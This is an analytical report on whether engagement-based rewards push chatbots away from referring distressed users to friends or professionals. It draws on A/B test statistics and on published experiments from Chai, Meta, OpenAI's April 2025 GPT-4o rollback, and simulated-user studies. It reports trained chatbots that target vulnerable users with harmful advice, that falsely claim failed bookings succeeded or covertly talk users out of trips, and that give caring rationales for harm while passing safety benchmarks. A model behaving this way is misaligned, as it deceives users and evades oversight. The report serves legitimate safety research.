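n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 0.072² ≈ 300,000

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Halving the difference quadruples the number of users needed, so two versions that differed by 0.036 days would need about 1.2 million users each. Running the test for longer may not help. Kohavi and colleagues found that for counts such as sessions per user, the variation between users grew over the month about as fast as new users arrived to offset it, and that only more users per day added precision.

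A large company can reach these numbers. The difference of 0.072 days is 0.3% of the 24 active days in the example, and Pinterest's researchers report statistically significant gains of 0.1% in month-long tests on a small share of traffic. But the company can detect a difference without knowing what caused it.

Companies may also release whichever version scored higher, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Suppose versions typically differ by about 1% in active days, or 0.24 days, for reasons unrelated to referral. With 300,000 users in each group, the version that never refers would then score higher about 62% of the time, instead of half. If each of 15 releases (Meta's number) offered such a choice, the non-referring version would be released about nine times rather than seven or eight. This pressure against referral is weak compared with training on use, but steady.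 Carroll and colleagues raise the same concern about recommender systems, where repeated retraining and tuning may push even a system trained on short-term measures toward whichever long-term strategies raise profits most.

Dilution shrinks the difference only in averages over all users. If the company analysed the 2% separately, the difference would be 3.6 days, and about 120 such users per group would be enough to detect it. An ordinary test with 6,000 users per group would include that many. To avoid biasing the comparison, the company would have to identify these users from what they wrote before the two versions' replies diverged.

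Pinterest's researchers added a penalty for images that users opened and abandoned within a second. The home page's overall figures improved, but over a longer period less active users returned less often, so the researchers set a different threshold for them. A company that split its results by user group in this way could use the results to protect referrals, or to measure how much use it loses through referrals.

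Dilution is also weaker when a developer uses a reward model to choose between versions of a chatbot. Han and colleagues averaged their heart predictor's scores over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, this average had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts from real users. They propose using the score to block releases that would do worse. A developer could do the same with a continuation predictor, which would compare versions on identical prompts without the noise of users' habits, and could fill the set with conversations about relationships. Han and colleagues warn, however, that signals as delayed as retention are much harder to predict.

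### Asking users later and measuring outcomes

A developer could instead ask the woman a week later whether the advice was good. Her answer would take into account the call to her sister and what came of it. Because the question is about that advice, the developer would also know what her rating applies to. Time spent away from the chatbot would not lower the score.

A delayed judgement can still penalize lost use if missing answers count against a reply. Suppose the question appears inside the app, and 80% of the users who kept talking open the app that day, against 50% of those who went to someone else. Suppose also that 60% of the first group and 90% of the second approve of the advice they got. If the developer scores approval as 1 and everything else, including silence, as 0, the reply that kept users talking averages 0.48 and the referral that worked averages 0.45, so the first scores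 higher even though a smaller share of users approved of it. Sending the question by email or leaving silence out of the average removes most of this error, though people who had a bad week may be less inclined to answer however they are asked.

Carroll and colleagues discuss two such questions for recommender systems: how much time a user would like to spend on a platform next month, and whether a user approves of how the system has changed them. They note that some of the answers conflict with platforms' interests. Someone who has grown attached to a chatbot may also sincerely approve of the attachment, so their approval does not show whether a referral would have been better.

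Outcome measures score the woman's situation, such as whether she is less lonely or whether she and her husband have settled anything. They are the only signals in the table that would reward a referral because it helped. They are slow and expensive to collect. Because one reply has little influence on a marriage, a developer would need to assign replies at random across many users to separate the reply's effect from other influences.

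An outcome measure would also encourage too much referral, because it counts what the woman gains from a counsellor but leaves out the counsellor's time, the fee and the waiting-list place that someone else needed. Whenever the counsellor would do slightly better than the chatbot, the reward favours referral, even if the chatbot would have done nearly as well for free. A developer who chose "contact with friends and family" as the measure would also reward sending people to relatives who make things worse.

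### Removing the incentive

The simplest way to remove the penalty is to give no credit for use, either in training or in choosing data and versions. Dropping use from the reward alone is not enough because, as Carroll and colleagues stress, incentives come from the whole training set-up and not only from the stated objective. A company that trains on helpfulness but chooses which version to release by thirty-day return still has the diluted penalty.

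A developer who ignores use gives up information. People leave chatbots that waste their time, and usage data records this reliably with little effort. In another Bing test, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and Kohavi and colleagues could still see the effect on those users' behaviour three months after the test ended. Without usage data, a developer would have to learn about such failures from complaints, surveys or graders. As a compromise, the developer could count use in conversations about code or travel and ignore it in conversations about health, grief or relationships. That preserves most of the information, but a classifier must sort the conversations correctly. The reward could also still penalize referral, because a woman who now talks to her sister in the evenings may ask fewer questions about travel.

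A second approach keeps use in the reward but leaves out the part of it that runs through the user's other relationships. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from parts of the world that they call delicate, meaning that it is hard to write down a reward for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. A person's political beliefs are their example. Their method has three steps:

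1. Choose a default behaviour for the system.
2. Estimate how the delicate part of the world would develop under that default.
3. Score every possible action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed in that way regardless.

They illustrate the method with a software agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and an ordinary agent pushes that person into the river. If the designers declare the person's position delicate, the agent is scored as though the person stayed on the path regardless of what it did, so pushing earns no reward and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it responds to changes in the person's position but has no reason to cause them.

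For the chatbot, the delicate part could be the support that the woman gets from other people. The developer estimates how much support she would have if the chatbot made no referral, and scores every reply as if she had that much. Her use is worth S after a reply that keeps her talking. It is also worth S after a referral, because the calculation leaves out her sister's help, so the cost C is zero. If the default were a referral instead, H would appear in both scores and cancel. With either default, neither reply has an advantage, so the choice between them depends on signals for helpfulness or safety.

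Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of method as hiding an incentive, because the real effect on use remains but the optimization ignores it. They contrast it with removing the incentive, for example by restricting what the system can do or penalizing influence on the user.

The method has costs, most of which Farquhar and colleagues list themselves:

- **Lower measured performance.** The well-behaved agent earns 1 where the ordinary one earns 10. A company would have to accept less use than it could get.
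- **A causal model.** Designers must decide what the relevant parts of the woman's life are and how they affect one another, and must be able to observe some of them. A chatbot usually has only her word for how often she talks to her sister.
- **No direct experiment.** Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the quantity the method needs, which is her use after a referral combined with the support she would have had without one. Designers have to estimate it in a simulation or make further assumptions.
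- **A moral choice.** Someone has to decide which parts of a user's life the system should have no reason to influence.

The method also protects the delicate part only against deliberate influence, so side effects have to be harmless on their own. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation periodically replaced the worst-scoring systems with copies of the best, much as a company selects versions, and the researchers changed only the score used to choose them. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with little loss of accuracy. The preferences still drifted because simulated users grew more interested in whatever they were shown, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

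A chatbot trained this way would have a similar gap. It would gain nothing by keeping the woman from her sister, but it would still gain from a long, absorbing conversation that took up her evening anyway. The recommender test also let the system pursue users' loyalty, on the view that building loyalty through good service is fine. If a developer did the same, the chatbot would still benefit from a referral that makes the woman trust it.

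### Needless referral

Developers could instead reward referral directly, or penalize its absence. How they do so determines which referrals they get. With a fixed bonus of B active days for each suggestion of another person, the chatbot's net gain is

B − p × (S − H)

The bonus for a referral is the same however the chatbot phrases it, but the expected reward lost from reduced use rises with p, the probability that the user follows the referral. The highest-reward reply is therefore a referral that nobody follows, such as a stock line about professional help at the end of every message.

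If the developer pays only for handoffs, the net gain becomes

p × (B − (S − H))

In the 30-day example, S − H is 9 days. With a bonus below that, the reward still favours ineffective referrals. With a bonus above it, the reward favours sending as many people as possible elsewhere. The chatbot would then earn as much for persuading a traveller with a train timetable question to ring a friend as for referring the woman who asked about her marriage. A payment can favour useful referrals over needless ones only if it depends on whether the user needed one, and neither bonus does.

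Referral fees can reward companies for referrals that don't help the user. Microsoft once tested six designs of a "Find a home" box on its property site, where it received a fee when visitors clicked through to partner sites. It judged the designs by revenue per user, and the winner raised revenue by almost 10% because more people clicked. That measure didn't depend on whether anyone found a home. If a chatbot earned a fee for each user it sent to a therapy service, and its developer selected versions by revenue, that selection would similarly push it toward referring people who were merely tired.

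Fear of liability has a similar effect, because a company may face a lawsuit if its chatbot fails to refer someone who then comes to harm, but almost never faces one for an unnecessary suggestion. If a missed emergency counts as heavily as 1,000 lost active days, an effective referral, which reduces use by 3.6 days, is worth making whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 0.36%, or about 1 in 280. A stock line that 2% of users act on reduces use by only 0.18 days, so it is worth adding whenever the chance exceeds about 1 in 5,600. Almost no one who gets the line at that threshold needs it. If the line is enough to protect the company in court, the company also has no reason to have the chatbot make the effective referral to the few who do.

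Users would probably learn to skip a referral that appears in every conversation. If the share of people needing help who followed it fell from 40% to 5%, 50 of every 1,000 would reach someone instead of 400, even though the chatbot had referred all of them.

Rewards based on written rules avoid penalizing referral if someone checks whether the referral suited the conversation. A developer can have another language model grade each reply against a list of rules, without any data on use. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) contains such rules, written to detect replies that prolong a conversation or invite return visits beyond what the user asked for. The grader looks for cliffhangers, remarks that make users feel guilty for having been away, assurances that the chatbot is always there, and too much warmth in reply to a factual question.

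Rules like these counteract pressure toward volume, but they do not require a referral. A chatbot could answer the woman politely every night, avoid every item on the list, and never mention her sister. The list may even prohibit some good referrals, because it also covers prompts to try something and report back. "Call her tonight and tell me how it went" could break the rule, although the follow-up would help the developer learn whether the call happened and might make the woman more likely to call.

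A rule that requires referral in certain situations, such as talk of suicide, closes that gap for those situations. But a reward for use would still favour the least effective referrals that comply. The rule would therefore have to describe a useful referral in some detail, perhaps by asking the chatbot to name a particular person or service and offer help with the first message. The grader would have to mark down bare mentions of outside help and referrals that the conversation gave no reason to make.

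## Training experiments in which users' reactions served as the reward

Whether rewarding use penalizes referral in practice depends on how training responds to real labels. Four teams have published relevant experiments: one at Chai Research, two at Meta, and a mostly academic group that used simulated users. They measured how chatbots and users changed when a particular reaction became the reward. None reported how often the chatbot suggested turning to another person, so the evidence is indirect.

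### A conversation that ends with a referral

Irvine and colleagues trained their reward models on 50 million partial conversations from Chai's app, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. A conversation with six replies appears six times. For every reply, the data include how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for a different reply, and any star rating. The chatbot in these 2023 experiments was a version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on novels. It was far weaker than current systems, but the team tested several training labels on live users and published each label's effect on chat volume and retention.

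Suppose the woman with the failing marriage had used such a chatbot and left after its sixth reply to phone her sister. The continuation labels, which require at least K further messages from her, would be:

| Chatbot's reply | Messages she sends afterwards | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks how her evening went | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Asks what her husband said | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
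| 3. Sympathizes about the argument | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Asks whether anyone else knows | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Asks whether she is close to her sister | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. "Call your sister tonight" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With K = 1, only the referral gets a 0. With K = 2, so does the question about her sister, which the chatbot needed to ask to find out whom to suggest. With K = 4, the last four replies get a 0, starting with the sympathetic remark. With K = 8, all six replies get a 0 because the conversation has fewer than eight. A larger K therefore also penalizes the replies that made a specific referral possible. Irvine and colleagues tried all four values and got the longest conversations with K = 2.

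A reward model learns very little from one conversation. Most people stop chatting because it is late or they are bored, regardless of the last reply, so every kind of reply sometimes gets a 0. The model learns to score referrals low only if users leave after referrals more often than after other replies, and it needs enough examples to detect the difference. If one reply in a thousand contains a referral, the team's smallest training set, with 62,000 replies, would contain about 62 referrals, and its largest, with 24 million, about 24,000. Every tenfold increase in the number of replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added only 5.

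Showing users only the best of four drafts can then have a large effect. Suppose a quarter of the drafts in some kind of conversation suggest another person, and the reward model always ranks those drafts below the rest. The user then sees a referral only when all four drafts contain one, which happens with probability

0.25⁴ ≈ 0.4%

With four drafts, a chatbot that refers in 90% of its drafts would still show a referral about 66% of the time. With 16 drafts, which the team also tested, it would do so about 19% of the time. These figures assume a reward model that makes no mistakes, and a real one would let more referrals through. Going from four drafts to 16 made conversations about 14% longer, but the team kept four because of the cost and the delay.

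### Longer conversations and more return visits

In its most informative test, Chai compared three reward models over 30 days. Each model served its own group of new users, and another group got the same chatbot with no reward model. The percentages are changes relative to the group with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
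| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding predicted continuation lengthened conversations more than six times as much as rewarding a prediction that the user would not regenerate the reply, but it raised retention only half as much (12.1% versus 24.7%). Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points. If those margins are standard errors, the difference is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. Combining the two signals raised retention by 30.3%, but the gap between that and 24.7% is smaller than its own margin of error, so the test does not establish that adding continuation brought any more people back.

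Fewer regenerations cannot fully explain why users returned to some chatbots more than others, because all three reward models cut the regeneration rate by about 8%, including the one that predicted only continuation. Users usually regenerate replies they are unhappy with, so giving fewer bad replies may help bring people back. But the models' replies must also have differed in some other quality, which Irvine and colleagues did not identify.

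The two labels treat referrals differently. If someone reads "Call your sister tonight" and picks up the phone instead of regenerating the reply or sending another message, the referral counts as a success under the regeneration label and a failure under the continuation label. The regeneration label could still penalize a referral that the user rejects and asks the chatbot to rewrite, which is closer to what a developer might want. It produced about four-fifths of the best retention gain without penalizing replies after which users left, so at least on this app, a company that wanted users back in a month had little need to reward the chatbot for prolonging the current conversation.

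Chai's usual procedure would probably have missed this, because the company would not have run a 30-day test on a reward model that lengthened conversations by only 3.6% when another lengthened them by 23.6%. Factors unrelated to what the chatbot writes can also easily change conversation length. An artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, almost as much as the regeneration label lengthened them.

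The test is limited as evidence about referral. Retention falls when a referral leads someone to use the chatbot less, so a company that chose models by retention, the last column of the table, would still have a reason to avoid the most effective referrals. The users had come to chat with fictional characters, friends and mentors, and few of them may have needed a referral in a given week. The retention gains also grew with the logarithm of the number of days, so a one-week test would have understated them.

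### Training examples chosen by predicted continuation

Meta's training of its chatbot characters is the closest recent parallel to Chai's experiment, but raters supplied the main reward, and predictions of whether users would keep chatting only helped to choose training examples. Nie and colleagues released eight versions to the public between August 2024 and March 2025. In their seven-day tests, the largest gain in breadth (roughly the share of days on which a user took part) was 8.8%, and the largest gain in depth (messages sent by participating users) was 19.4%.

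The paper's introduction reports gains in both measures for seven of the eight versions, but the detailed results show them for only six. The eighth version of the model lost 0.4% in breadth, well within its margin of error, and the twelfth lost 2.9% in depth. Depth generally rose more than breadth. If each version had kept the previous gains and the gains had compounded, breadth would have risen by about a fifth over the eight releases and depth by about three-quarters. Meta's process therefore mostly got people who already used the characters to write more. Seven days is too short to tell whether they were still using the characters a month later.

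These gains can't be attributed specifically to the continuation label, because Nie and colleagues describe no test of the same model with and without the continuation prediction. They did run separate A/B tests of several other changes. Letting the characters generate images on request raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole gain of the version that introduced it. Starting reinforcement learning from recent conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%. The results do show that a large company could raise usage repeatedly with a reward for engaging replies, and that it used a continuation label while doing so.

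The team's reward model for user traffic scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any release, while a similar model for internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. Depth then fell in the live test. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they decided to keep such win rates below 65% from then on. Such a ceiling limits how much any one release can change the chatbot, whatever the reward favours. If the reward did disfavour referrals, they would probably decline gradually over several releases.

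The team also listed reasons not to optimize directly for predicted user signals. One, which they call ending bias, is that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The last reply before a user leaves can therefore get a thumbs-up and a continuation label of zero. Because Meta's ranking used predictions of both signals, the thumbs-up prediction favored replies that ended a conversation well, including a referral that the user appreciated, while the continuation prediction counted against them. The net effect would depend on the weight of each prediction.

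Raters' preferences may also have pushed the chatbot toward replies that keep users talking. In a small study, the continuation and thumbs-up predictions ranked versions of the chatbot in much the same order as the model of raters' preferences did. If raters who pick the more engaging reply tend to pick the one that keeps users talking, much of the continuation label's effect would remain after the label was removed.

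Nie and colleagues describe the product as supporting conversations about "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but none of their metrics measures users' wellbeing or counts referrals. For safety, they use automatic classifiers, human review of uncertain cases and adversarial testing, which they say are meant to reduce both safety violations and unnecessary refusals. The metrics closest to wellbeing or referrals concern tone. They used language models to judge how often the characters refused harmless requests or lectured the user, and a rule-based check to count stock phrases. Between the fourth and eleventh versions, the share of replies without a preachy tone rose from 76% to 95%.

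A suggestion to see a counsellor could count as a lecture, an unnecessary refusal, a stock phrase or none of these, depending on its wording and on the judge. Some of the improvement in tone may therefore have come from fewer referrals. If the lost referrals were the moralizing kind that nobody acts on, users lost little. It is unclear from the published figures whether they were that kind or useful ones.

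### A reward that favoured goodbyes

Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions came to overuse farewells such as "bye, sending love!". A reward for continued use would instead have favoured longer conversations. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

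The middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the third received 28% more. That baseline version received only about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies, so these gains amount to about 10 and 28 extra hearts. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a referral is most likely to matter. But the average score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% in the middle version and 16% in the third, and both versions gave slightly more unsafe replies.

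Even a weight of 0.1 nearly tripled the share of replies containing "bye", to 2.0%, although the researchers saw the repetitive farewells only at 0.3. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot answered each message with another goodbye. In a comparison of replies to a user's greeting, the reply that scored higher for hearts treated the conversation as over.

These farewells do not make a referral more likely, because they end the conversation without directing the user to anyone, even when a lonely user has only said hello. But they show that training on user reactions does not always produce a chatbot that prolongs conversations. Whether it does depends on when users react.

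In one example from the paper that comes closer to a referral, a user told the chatbot they were having a bad day. The version trained without hearts expressed sympathy, offered to listen, and asked what was on the user's mind. The version trained on hearts also expressed sympathy, but ended with a list of resources for anyone who needed immediate support or someone to talk to, and its reply got a higher predicted score. The researchers attributed this to users being more likely to put a heart on an offer of resources than on another question. They chose the example to illustrate a large difference in score, so it doesn't show how often this happened, and nobody knows whether the user contacted any of the services. The example suggests that a reward for approval can favour a referral that a reward for continuation would penalize.

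Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. They compared users' first-day reactions with whether those users were active between days 8 and 14, controlling for first-day use. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

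This is a correlation among users, not an effect of the training. People who like the product may both give hearts and return, whatever the chatbot writes. If the share means hearts per reply, the strongest version raised it by only 0.028 percentage points, which by the same relation would predict an increase of about 0.02% in the odds of staying. The researchers report live test results only for hearts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot that says goodbye more often keeps or loses its users.

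### Learning which users reward harmful advice

Some users may approve of replies that harm them, which makes their approval a poor safeguard. Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users, because exposing real people to the models they expected to produce could have been unethical and would have been expensive. Another language model played the users, who brought a chatbot their problems, asked it to book tickets, sought advice about risky choices, or raised political questions. That model also rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on both. They then collected new conversations from the updated chatbot and repeated the process.

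In the most important version, only 2% of the users with personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement, and the researchers had described these users to the chatbot as gullible or overdependent on it. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. After training, the chatbot encouraged the harmful plans of the 2% and continued to advise the others properly, which got it the highest reward because both groups liked its answers.

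The chatbot learned to tell the groups apart even without an obvious sign of weakness. When the researchers replaced the character descriptions with users' favourite colours, so that vulnerable users liked red and the others blue, the chatbot learned to treat people according to colour, and learned this faster than it had with the descriptions. In another variant, vulnerable and other users opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of those with the rest. Half of the users were vulnerable in these variants, so the chatbot trained on far more conversations with vulnerable users than in the 2% case.

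A referral reduces use most when the user depends heavily on the chatbot, so training on use would most strongly discourage referring those users, if the chatbot can recognize them. If a chatbot refers 80% of people in distress and training stops it from referring the most dependent 2% of them, its overall referral rate falls only to 78.4%. Auditors counting referrals over a broad sample of conversations could easily mistake this drop for noise.

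The experiment by Williams and colleagues does not establish that rewarding continued use would penalize referrals, because its reward was approval and its conversations lasted one or two turns. A simulated user could not stop using the chatbot the next day, so the reward would not fall if she called her sister. If she liked being told to call, the referral would have earned a high rating. Social isolation was one of the twelve problems that simulated users brought, alongside gambling, drinking and theft, but the main results combine all twelve. Even a bad result on social isolation would have shown the chatbot pleasing users by agreeing with their wish to withdraw, not discouraging outside contact to keep them using it.

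The researchers also tried longer conversations, with rewards over as many as ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. This is a forecast, and the experiment provides no evidence that a chatbot can learn over many turns to make itself indispensable.

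The researchers also made the simulated users vulnerable by instructing the models playing them to reward encouragement, so the experiment can't establish how many real people behave that way. They argue that the number need not be large. If 2% of users is enough to produce the harmful replies, the result matters as long as a small minority of real users are like this. The same training also produced harmful replies in three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, up to 27 billion parameters.

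### Safeguards that hid the problem

In one of the two common remedies tested in the same experiments, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful advice. They did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model was safer, although it gave nearly as much harmful advice. Without the safety examples, a chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users scored about the same on these tests as the original.

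As a second remedy, the researchers used a separate language model to remove training conversations it judged harmful. This often reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it. In the booking scenario, the booking tool always failed and the user could not see the error. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which was harder to detect. This happened even though the researchers had told the filtering model that hiding errors from users counts as deception.

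The analogous failure for referral would be hard to notice. A filter could remove replies that tell a woman her sister won't understand, which any judge would recognize as harmful. Replies that respond kindly to a mention of her sister and then return to the subject of her husband would pass, because each is harmless on its own. A filter that judges conversations one at a time can't detect that a chatbot does this more often than it used to. Detecting that would require counting such replies across many conversations and comparing different kinds of users.

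Asking the model for its reasons would not have helped much. When the researchers let one trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even in cases written to make that difficult. So a chatbot that had learned to withhold referrals might well give a caring explanation, for example that the user was not ready to talk to anyone else.

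### What real users reward

A later study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), measured how well simulated users like those in these experiments stand in for people. The researchers recruited 530 people in 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years before. They had used those earlier ratings to train two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one on everybody's ratings pooled and one that also adapted to each individual. Participants talked to both versions, the original model, and a version that received a description of the user in its instructions, without knowing which was which, and then ranked all four. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant.

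The simulated users got the overall order of the models nearly right, and their estimates of each model's popularity had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the human ones. They were much worse at predicting individuals' choices. GPT-4o picked the same favourite as the person it was playing 32% of the time when it held the conversations itself and 40% when it read the person's actual conversations, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings 69% of the time.

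Simulated users reproduce differences between people poorly. This weakens the most specific result of Williams and colleagues, their finding about the 2%, because it concerns such differences. Real vulnerable users might give less consistent signals than simulated ones, and a chatbot would then need more data to identify them. However, the real participants did reward flattery on average, as the simulation assumes.

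Kirk and colleagues had another language model score every reply for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Training on people's ratings raised sycophancy by 0.5 points and relationship-seeking by 0.63. Relationship-seeking means behaving like a friend instead of a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences. With reply length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher out of 100, and each extra point of relationship-seeking with one 1.1 points higher. The increase was larger for specific, concrete replies, at 4.9 points. The trained models' advantage was about the same when people talked about their emotional wellbeing, which the training conversations had not covered.

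Those gains in friendliness are modest, and their link with ratings is a correlation. But they come from real people, and they suggest how training on approval might affect referrals without ever penalizing one. A chatbot that behaves more like a friend provides more of what the woman's sister would, so her use after a stay becomes more valuable relative to her use after a handoff, and she may feel less need to act on a referral. Studies that follow users over time are needed to show whether this happens outside a 52-minute experiment.

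The participants' behaviour also differed from their judgements. The researchers recorded which model each person spoke to first and how much they wrote to each. The top model on these measures matched people's stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time. People clearly preferred the model trained on pooled ratings to the original, but they didn't write more to it. A chatbot trained on ratings may therefore behave quite differently from one trained on continued use, and results from one kind of reward can't be assumed to apply to the other.

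### An experiment that would measure referral

None of these five experiments reports what happened to referrals or handoffs. An experiment to measure this could start without new users, because Chai Research released its models, code and labeled conversations.

A researcher could take conversations in which someone describes a failing marriage, a bereavement or loneliness, and write three replies to each: one that asks another question, one that suggests a particular person to call, and one that ends the conversation with a good night. The continuation model and the regeneration model would then score all three. If the continuation model scored the referral and the good night equally far below the question, it would be penalizing endings in general. If it scored the referral lower than the good night, it would be penalizing referrals in particular, perhaps because people who receive them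 tend to leave. The results would show which replies the reward favours, but only for users of a companion app in 2023.

To find out what a chatbot learns from users' reactions, a researcher would have to train several copies of the same model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the added signal: nothing, thumbs-up, continuation within ten minutes, or return after 30 days. The starting model should refer people in perhaps 30% of suitable conversations, so that there are replies with and without referrals to compare during training. The researcher would then run each copy on the same set of prompts and measure its referral rate. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a fall from 30% to 25% takes about 1,250 replies per copy, which cost almost nothing to generate.

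Measuring only the referral rate would miss the most likely change under the theory, which is that referrals become less effective. Graders could score how specific each referral is and whether the chatbot offers to help with the first step. Measuring handoffs requires real people, because simulated users have no one to contact. The researcher could ask users a week later whether they had contacted anyone. If the share who had fell from 40% to 30%, about 350 referred users per copy would be enough to detect it. The findings of Williams and colleagues are a reason to recruit more heavy and isolated users than a random sample would include, and to report their results separately.

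Deliberately training a chatbot to keep distressed people from their families would be hard to justify. A safer experiment would hold every copy of the chatbot to a minimum standard, including mandatory referrals in emergencies, and would stop as soon as any copy did measurably worse. Companies could also count referrals in the A/B tests they already run, using a classifier to read replies they already have.

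The results could contradict the theory. If the copy trained on continuation referred people as often and as specifically as the copy with no added signal, then the helpfulness and safety rewards would outweigh the penalty at that weight. If the copies trained on 30-day return referred more than the others, the trust a good referral earns would add more use than the referral displaces.

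## How companies choose which model to release

The experiments above tested the effect of a particular reward, but a company choosing a model to release weighs many measures at once, and outsiders rarely learn which one decided the choice. The best-documented choice concerns an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI also published two accounts.

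### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began to track usage closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to count how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, said in an interview that this was controversial. Until then the company had mostly cared whether its demonstrations impressed people, and some colleagues asked why it would matter if anyone used them. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

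For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI chose a handful based on their scores on intelligence and safety tests, then A/B tested them on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. A member of the team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

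OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. Users complained almost immediately about absurd flattery. As a joke, one of them proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, and the chatbot told them the plan had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

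That previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also prone to flattery. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A company has to release a model's good and bad behaviors together, so a version that rarely suggested calling a family member could reach hundreds of millions of people because it was better at coding.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more worried about a change in tone and style, though some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The employees described a Slack channel about sycophancy, which suggests that somebody had identified the problem. OpenAI published its account a week after a public embarrassment and had a reason to describe the failure as a blind spot. The employees may also have had motives,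 which readers cannot judge without knowing who they are. Both sides agree that staff had doubts, that the test users responded well, and that OpenAI gave more weight to the test users. It has since called this the wrong decision.

### Thumbs-ups in training, return visits in testing

Two user signals affected HH at different stages. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The employees similarly said that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

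OpenAI considered return visits when it compared versions it had already trained, and none of the accounts describes daily return as a reward in training. So training put little pressure on HH against referring users to other people, and choosing between versions added only weak pressure, because return visits were averaged over all users.

The two signals probably still reinforced each other. Training on approval made the chatbot more flattering, and people came back to it more often. A referral may then reduce use by more than it did before, as with the friendlier models that Kirk and colleagues trained, even if the company never rewarded use in training.

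Some invented numbers show how much a single choice between versions could change referral. Suppose a company picks the version with the highest return rate out of five. Suppose the versions' referral rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that return and referral have a correlation of −0.2 across versions. The best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version refers less often than the average candidate by

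0.2 × 1.16 × 5 ≈ 1.2 percentage points

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each of five updates started from the version chosen in the previous round, the referral rate would fall by about 6 points in total. Safety training could easily reverse a change of that size. The correlation between referrals and retention is also a guess, and it could be positive if versions that give better advice both refer users more often and keep more of them.

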